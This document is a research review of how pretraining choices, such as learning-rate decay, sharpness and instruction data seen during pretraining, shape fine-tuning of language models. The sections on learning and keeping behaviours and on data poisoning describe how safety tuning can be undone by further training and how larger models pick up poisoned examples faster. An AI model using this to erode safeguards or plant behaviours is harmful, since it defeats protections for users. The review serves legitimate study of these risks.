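Tuning checkpoints from a single pretraining run lets researchers vary the number of tokens without training a new model for each count. Sun and Dredze did this in *Amuro and Char* (2024) and found that a stronger base model did not necessarily become a stronger tuned one. If the learning rate falls during the run, however, the lower rate could explain such a result instead of the extra text. Two papers from 2026 argue that the lower rate causes much of the harm to later tuning.

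Their argument concerns *sharpness*, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½sx², where s is the sharpness and x is the distance from the lowest point. An update with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηs)x. When s is above 2/η, every update overshoots the lowest point and leaves the model further from it than before, so training cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp regions, and halving the rate doubles the maximum sharpness at which training can settle.

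Real pretraining uses more complicated updates, so this threshold is only a guide. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the effect in checkpoints from five language models. They measured sharpness by adding noise to the parameters and recording how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, had trained at a constant learning rate that dropped only near the end of pretraining. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall.

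In SmolLM3, forgetting after tuning jumped at the same point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more pretraining tokens alone cause the damage, because sharpness and forgetting should then have risen throughout the trillions of tokens before it.

The falling learning rate doesn't easily explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, though, because in those the rate fell to zero however much text the model had seen. Longer runs may give sharpness more time to grow because they make more updates at each low rate. That would reconcile the two results, but it is a guess.

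Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 1B and 8B models, built like Llama 3, either holding the learning rate constant after a short warm-up or lowering it on one of several schedules. In some runs, they added mid-training, a second stage of pretraining on selected text. They then tuned every model on demonstrations from the Tülu 3 collection, trying a wide range of learning rates for each.

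The table shows how far the constant-rate model was ahead of or behind the best of the other schedules, in points on an average of several benchmarks.

| Pretraining | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

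In all six comparisons, the model pretrained with a constant learning rate was worse before tuning but better after it. The margins are small, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be noise. But each comparison was with the best of six or seven alternatives, which should have favoured the alternatives, so the consistent result is fairly convincing.

The other schedules left the 1B models in regions two to three times as sharp. Sharper base models also tended to score lower after tuning, though the correlation of −0.71 is based on only seven models.

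This experiment shows that lowering the learning rate can hurt a tuned model. Two base models of the same size, pretrained on the same number of tokens, can therefore respond differently to the same demonstrations, and the one with the better benchmark scores before tuning may be the worse choice. Yano and colleagues compared schedules at the same number of tokens, so their experiment doesn't show that extra text is harmless.

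### Gentler tuning

The learning rate during tuning also affects how much general ability a model keeps. Rofin and colleagues tuned four 1B models at a range of rates and compared them at the same loss on the training examples. Tuning always reduced the models' general ability, but at any given loss, those tuned at lower rates kept more of it and their internal representations changed less.

To find out why, the team looked at individual updates. As an update grew larger, the representations changed roughly in proportion, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. For example, if a step of size z changes the representations by z and lowers the loss by 2z − z², a step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.36, or 1.8 per unit of change. A step of 1 lowers it by 1, or 1 per unit. Steps of size 1 therefore cause 1.8 times as much change as steps of size 0.2 for the same reduction in loss.

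At the same learning rate, tuning updates to later pretraining checkpoints were more likely to overshoot, and the checkpoints' representations changed more, as if the rate were higher. A learning rate that worked on an older, less heavily pretrained model may therefore be too high for a newer one.

Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the target task. Springer and colleagues had warned that a low rate can harm that performance. The newer results suggest that, with enough updates, a model trained at a low rate can fit the demonstrations as well as one trained at a higher rate and forget less. But the comparison measured only how well the models fit the demonstrations, not how well they answer new prompts. The tradeoff between learning and forgetting may be less severe than it looked in 2025, but it still exists.

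### Would larger models run into the same problem?

Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in 7B OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only partly reassuring, because those models had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 per parameter, or 2.5 trillion tokens in total. If the decline depends on tokens per parameter, a 7B model would reach the same point at roughly 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 8B.

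Nobody has shown that tokens per parameter is the right measure. If the learning-rate schedule matters more, the turning point could come at very different token counts in two models of the same size, or not at all. Yano and colleagues' results suggest that the schedule still matters for larger models, since the constant rate helped at least as much at 8B as at 1B. Nearly all of Rofin and colleagues' experiments used models between 1B and 3B, apart from the sharpness measurements on Apertus 8B. There is little direct evidence either way for the very large base models behind leading assistants.

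### Learning a behaviour and keeping it

A model can be easy to tune, in that it learns a behaviour quickly, and still lose that behaviour quickly when training continues. Suppose one base model learns to decline dangerous requests from 200 demonstrations but stops declining them after 50 contrary ones. Another needs 1,000 demonstrations to learn this but still declines after 800 contrary ones. The first needs less data to tune, but a company that plans to release its model's parameters for anyone to train further would probably prefer the second.

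*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) reports that tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when they are trained further, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. If so, greater model size and more pretraining data, which reduce the number of demonstrations needed to establish a behaviour, may also make that behaviour less durable.

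This result could be consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining made pretrained abilities easier to damage, though the two seem to conflict. Springer and colleagues measured how much a model forgot during tuning, while Ji and colleagues looked at what happened when training continued afterwards. A model that is more sensitive to parameter changes could show both effects. Rofin and colleagues suggest that sharper models are quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which after tuning can include the assistant's behaviour. Sensitivity doesn't explain why the model would move back towards its pretrained behaviour in particular. Perhaps a few thousand demonstrations leave most of what pretraining taught intact, so later training can bring it back without teaching it again.

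Developers can protect pretrained abilities by mixing pretraining text into the tuning data, without choosing a less heavily pretrained model. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that this greatly reduced forgetting, as measured by loss on general web text. OpenAI had earlier done the same during reinforcement learning, which reduced the alignment tax on some tests.

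Training fewer parameters helps too. When Zhang and colleagues tuned all the parameters, their models usually got worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and more tuning data often made this worse. LoRA and prompt tuning preserved most of that ability at every model size and length of pretraining they tried, but extra demonstrations helped less with these methods.

Kotha and Liang also found that a model forgot less if it trained on some of the target data before the final stage of training. Many developers now similarly include assistant data before the final stage.

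### Base models that have already seen demonstrations

A base model's pretraining text may include questions followed by helpful answers, as SmolLM3's did. Some developers don't publish their pretraining text, so outsiders can't tell how much of it looks like a chat with an assistant.

Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, measured the effect of adding instruction demonstrations to continued pretraining. They assembled 130 million English and Japanese demonstrations, totalling more than 90 billion tokens, that covered code, maths, reasoning and general requests. They then continued pretraining four base models, with between 1B and 2B parameters, on mixtures of these demonstrations and ordinary text. Every run lasted 25,000 updates, so models that saw more demonstrations did not train for longer. Finally, they instruction-tuned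 each model on the same set of about a million examples.

MT-Bench scores rose with the share of demonstrations in the mixture, mostly between 0% and 20%, and levelled off at around 80%. The pattern was the same with and without the final instruction tuning, so even a million ordinary tuning examples didn't fully make up for leaving demonstrations out of the earlier stage.

Demonstrations seen in pretraining distort a count of the examples needed for tuning. Suppose a model needs 10,000 demonstrations to become a decent assistant. A base model that saw none in pretraining needs all 10,000 in tuning, while one that saw 9,500 needs only 500 more. The second looks twenty times as efficient, but the total is the same. In practice, pretraining can include far more demonstrations than tuning. Kodama and Oda's collection for continued pretraining was about 130 times the size of their tuning set.

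Earlier exposure should also reduce the benefit of each further example, as pre-learned data size does in Lin and colleagues' work. Consistent with this, Kodama and Oda found that continued pretraining largely determined how well their models could code, whereas maths and reasoning kept improving during instruction tuning. A researcher who counted only the tuning examples would conclude that these models needed very few coding demonstrations.

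The Llama comparison may reflect a similar effect. On Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curves, each doubling of the coding demonstrations raises Llama 2 7B's score by 10% and Llama 3 8B's by only 3%. On maths, the gap is smaller, with increases of 14% and 9%. Llama 3's coding curve is high and flat, as it would be if its pretraining text had included many coding exercises with solutions. Meta hasn't published that text, so this can't be checked directly, and a model that was better at coding for other reasons might produce the same curve.

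In Kodama and Oda's results, the demonstrations helped most in the models with the most pretraining, which suggests that heavy pretraining did not stop these models from learning. Two of the four models had trained on about 12,000 tokens per parameter, nearly five times the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline. The table shows English MT-Bench scores for the models trained on an equal mix of the four kinds of demonstration.

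| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | English MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 5.50 |
| llm-jp-3, 1.8B | 2.1 trillion | 1,200 | 5.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | up to 9 trillion | up to 9,000 | 4.72 |
| The team's own model, 1.3B | 15.6 trillion | 12,000 | 4.60 |

The two most heavily pretrained models, Qwen2.5 and the team's own, came first and last respectively. The team's model had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 91% of them English, yet it scored lower in English than llm-jp-3, which had trained on about an eighth as much text, with roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English. llm-jp-3 has 0.5B more parameters, but that is a modest advantage compared with the difference in training text. Qwen2.5's developers may have included demonstrations in its pretraining, which would give it an advantage that the token count doesn't reflect.

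## Why would size change what one example teaches?

A base model that saw many demonstrations in pretraining needs fewer in tuning, because tuning mainly has to bring out behaviour the model has already learned. Some researchers think nearly all tuning works this way. If they are right, a larger base model needs fewer examples because it can already do more of what the examples show. Other explanations are based on how many ways the parameters have to change, or on how often the model already produces a good answer.

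### Selecting a behaviour

Lambert defends the first view in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that tuning extracts and amplifies useful behaviours already in the base model. As an example, he says his team raised the average score of OLMoE, an open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. He also writes that bigger base models can absorb a wider variety of changes, but the essay gives no evidence for this.

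A simple calculation shows how a larger model could need fewer examples if tuning selects among behaviours the model already has. Suppose a base model can either answer a question or ramble, and the odds of answering start at 1 to 1,000. If each demonstration doubles the odds, the model needs 17 demonstrations to reach a 99% chance of answering. A larger model that starts at 1 to 30 needs 12. If the larger model also starts at 1 to 1,000 but each demonstration quadruples the odds, it needs 9. In every case, further demonstrations add almost nothing. Real tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, but format errors disappear early, which is consistent with selection. Tuned models also tend to drift back towards pretrained behaviour, which is consistent with selection too, since selecting one behaviour need not erase the others.

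In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly related to style and safety, such as "However" and "sorry", while the two models usually agreed on factual words.

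This measure makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model is always given the chat model's earlier words, which steer it towards the same answer, and many of those words can be continued in only one way. Even at these rates, a 250-token answer contains about 20 tokens outside the base model's top three, and changing an early one can change the rest of the answer.

The main objection to the elicitation view is that tuning can also teach skills. Lambert cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset on which a model's maths scores kept improving up to 14.3 million examples, but replies that most of the gain came early and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can outperform training on millions of written solutions. He also rejects the idea that tuning is superficial, because it can greatly improve reasoning.

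Lambert's version of the theory is hard to refute, however. He concedes that it is difficult to know whether a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. On that assumption, almost any improvement can count as elicitation.

### The gap between base and tuned models

The theory makes a testable prediction about size. If larger base models can already produce more of the desired behaviour, tuning should change their outputs less. The gap in scores between base and tuned models should also shrink with size, provided the evaluation elicits the base model's abilities.

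Lin, Ravichander and colleagues made their token comparisons only at 7B, so these comparisons can't test the prediction. But they also tried to get assistant behaviour from base models by prompting alone, using general instructions and three carefully written sample answers. Model judges rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Base, three examples | Chat version |
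|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the examples, the 7B base model came close to its chat version, and the 70B base model slightly beat its chat version. The 70B model scored 4.62 with just one example. These results agree with the prediction, but most of the difference between the sizes comes from safety. Without the safety score, the prompted 7B model trails its chat version by only 0.02, and the 70B model leads by 0.10. Mistral 7B also beat its tuned version when prompted this way, so a base model doesn't have to be large to do well.

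*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* covers a wider range of sizes. Its metric, pass@20, counts a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^20. That chance is 64% when p is 5%, and 99% when p is 20%. Pass@20 is therefore a reasonable test of what a base model can already do, but a poor test of what tuning adds. Raising p from 20% to 60% matters a lot to users but adds only about a point to pass@20.

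The table gives results on Math-500. The last column uses a second automatic grader on the same answers.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | Change, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.0 | 78.0 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
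| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Tuning improves the Llama models much less at 70B than at 3B. Qwen3's smallest model also gains more than its larger ones. The paper concludes that tuning helps small models most, and that base models above 70B perform competitively with tuned ones on this test. Size can't fully explain the differences, though, since the smallest model in the table gains much less than the 3B Llama. It also starts 22 points above Llama 3 70B, so what a model learned in pretraining seems to matter more here than its parameter count.

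The sampling method also favoured the base models. Each of their twenty attempts began with a different first token, so the attempts varied. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which raises every token's probability to the power of 20 before rescaling. If one token has a probability of 55% and the only alternative has 45%, the first becomes about 55 times as likely as the second. Many of the tuned models' attempts were probably nearly identical, so their pass@20 was closer to a score for one attempt.

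Formatting also complicated the comparison. The tuned models had to put their answers in a set format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. On GSM8K, without solved examples in the prompt, the tuned 8B Qwen scored 67.9%, below the tuned 0.6B's 84.8%. With eight examples, the 8B model scored 96.1%. Its low score without examples is much more likely to reflect trouble with the format than weaker reasoning.

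We could learn little about the value of an example from these gaps, even if they were measured perfectly, because each developer tuned its models on its own data, in amounts that the comparison doesn't control. The Qwen team also distilled its smaller models from larger ones. A 38-point gain at 3B and a 7-point gain at 70B could therefore reflect differences in the examples, the number of examples or the training methods. The results bear on how much the base models could already do, but that is only half of what an explanation based on elicitation has to cover.

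### Fewer directions to change

Another explanation is that tuning a larger model may amount to finding fewer unknowns, in which case it should take fewer examples. Fitting a straight line takes two points because a line has two unknowns, and fitting a curve with ten unknowns takes ten.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a way to count them. They froze the pretrained parameters, θ₀, and trained only a short list of d numbers, z:

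θ = θ₀ + P × z

P is a fixed random projection that spreads the d numbers across all the parameters. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest d that reaches 90% of ordinary tuning's performance. For example, if ordinary tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

They measured it on two tasks: judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether two questions mean the same thing. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained to fill in hidden words. The large versions have about three times as many parameters as the base versions.

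| Model | Paraphrases | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa large | 207 | 774 |

Tuning RoBERTa large to recognise paraphrases required adjusting about 200 numbers, even though the model has hundreds of millions of parameters. The number needed, called the intrinsic dimension, also kept falling as a RoBERTa base model was pretrained for longer and its checkpoints were tested on six tasks.

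In their theory, when a model is tuned in this restricted way on m examples, its error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by at most a constant times √(d/m), where d is this number. Halving d therefore halves the number of examples needed for the same bound. Going from RoBERTa base to large would then cut the examples needed by a factor of 4.3 for paraphrases and 1.2 for questions, or about 2.6 and 1.1 per doubling of size. These are close to some of the trade-off rates from much newer models, though that may be a coincidence.

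The bound also suggests that larger models gain less from each doubling of the data. With the constant left out, going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples lowers √(d/m) by 0.08 when d is 800 and by 0.04 when d is 200. Both reductions are the same percentage, as in Zhang and colleagues' multiplicative law.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. A bound only limits how large the error can be, and ordinary tuning is not confined to d directions. Each model's target also depends on its own best score, so a larger model with a lower intrinsic dimension may be reaching a different level of accuracy. The trend across sizes comes from existing models with different pretraining, because the team lacked the resources to pretrain one recipe at many sizes. The trend also depends on the method. The table uses a version that lets each layer scale its changes separately. Without that scaling,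 BERT large had a higher intrinsic dimension than BERT base on paraphrases, 2,493 against 1,861.

### Is a good answer within reach?

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how much probability a base model gives to good responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward a response that the model produces, so a good response with almost no probability may never influence training.

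To measure this, they compare the model with a source of good responses. For a number of attempts N, the *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = probability that π(y) / π̂(y) ≥ N

Here y is a response drawn from the source, π is the probability the source gives it, and π̂ is the probability the model gives it. Cov_N is roughly the share of good responses that the model is too unlikely to produce in N attempts, so lower values are better. The team proved that Cov_N closely tracks how far the best of about N responses from the model falls short of the source's performance.

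Validation loss doesn't always reflect this. Suppose model A gives every good response a tenth of the probability it should have, while model B is almost exactly right on 90% of them but gives the other 10% a millionth of the right probability. B has the lower loss because its average shortfall in log probability is about 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 for A. But with 100 attempts, A can reach all the good responses, while B misses a tenth of them. In the team's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, a related measure of loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success over many attempts.

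Chen and colleagues did not compare model sizes. But if a larger model assigns more probability to good answers, coverage could explain why two models learn different amounts from the same prompt. In reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a prompt, the model learns from the differences between them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore describes useful problems as those a given base model solves sometimes but not always. This table gives the chance that sixteen attempts include at least one success and one failure, for hypothetical success rates.

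| Problem | Smaller model's success rate | Chance of mixed results | Larger model's success rate | Chance of mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1% | 1.6% | 5% | 56% |
| Easy | 50% | Almost 100% | 99% | 15% |

The larger model learns more than the smaller one from the hard problem and less from the easy one. Two studies that use problems of different difficulty could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of size, and both could be right.

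Demonstrations work differently because they supply the answer, so a model can learn from a solution it would never have found. The text's probability under the base model still seems to matter, since datasets in earlier experiments helped most when that probability was high.

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) presents a mathematical framework in which varied and balanced pretraining builds hidden abilities that later training can activate. In this framework, supervised tuning works best with a few difficult examples, and too many can weaken what pretraining built. Reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks are not too hard. The theory was tested with GPT-2 on synthetic data, a much simpler setting than training an assistant. Its claim that too many examples can do harm also fits poorly with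 Dong and colleagues' maths results, where a 7B model was still improving at 110,142 solutions.

### When an ability first appears

All these accounts allow for a model so weak that a small set of examples does nothing for it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured where that stops being true. On some tests, models score no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain point, after which scores start to rise. The team calls this the point of emergence and describes it with

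score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the point of emergence (the loss below which the score starts to rise above B), and A is how fast the score rises as loss falls further. Tuning on the task raises E, so weaker models, which have higher losses, can begin to succeed. More tuning data raises E further.

Suppose A is 100 points per nat, B is zero, and E is 1.8 before tuning, 2.0 after 500 examples and 2.2 after 8,000.

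| Pretraining loss | Untuned score | 500 examples | 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.7 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The weakest model gains nothing from the first 500 examples, while the other two improve. Going from 500 to 8,000 examples adds 10 points for the weakest model and 20 for each of the others. Under this formula, a stronger model gains more from new examples only when the weaker one has not passed the point of emergence. But Snell and colleagues chose the formula to locate that point, not to predict scores far beyond it.

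One test of the idea used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of base models, at 3B, 7B and 13B. On GSM8K and MMLU, tuning moved the point of emergence by the same amount at all three sizes when the models had the same pretraining loss. This suggests that size helps mainly by lowering pretraining loss, and that a smaller model with enough extra pretraining could respond to the examples in much the same way.

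That can't be true of every pretraining recipe. Yano and colleagues found that the base model with better scores before tuning could score worse afterwards, depending on the learning-rate schedule. The coverage results also show that a model with lower loss is not necessarily more likely to produce good answers. Equal loss may be a good guide only within one model family trained in one way.

The effect of tuning data was regular enough that the team could use tuned 3B checkpoints alone to predict where untuned models would begin to succeed on four tests, with errors below 0.1 nats. They don't know why tuning moves the point where models begin to succeed. It might speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused, or it might bring out an ability the model already has, so the result doesn't settle whether tuning teaches abilities or elicits them.

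Chance may also affect the model size at which an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that models of the same size could succeed or fail at a task depending on the random seed used in training. A sudden jump in performance between two sizes can therefore reflect a gradual rise in the share of training runs that succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined checkpoints from existing Pythia models at five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. It linked sudden gains to the moment a model learned the attention patterns a task needs. Most comparisons of tuning across sizes use one pretrained model per size, so some of the differences they find between sizes may be due to chance.

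### Learning unwanted behaviour

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tuned 24 models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on datasets in which a small share of the examples showed unwanted behaviour. Larger models generally learned that behaviour faster, so learning quickly from examples doesn't depend on the examples being good. After five passes over the data, the trend was statistically significant for two of the three behaviours tested and pointed the same way for the third. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models learned less of the unwanted behaviour. All 24 models had already been safety-tuned, so the overall trend may partly mean that this tuning is easier to undo in larger models. The team suggests testing whether harmless behaviour shows an equally strong trend, which would help separate that possibility from faster learning in general.
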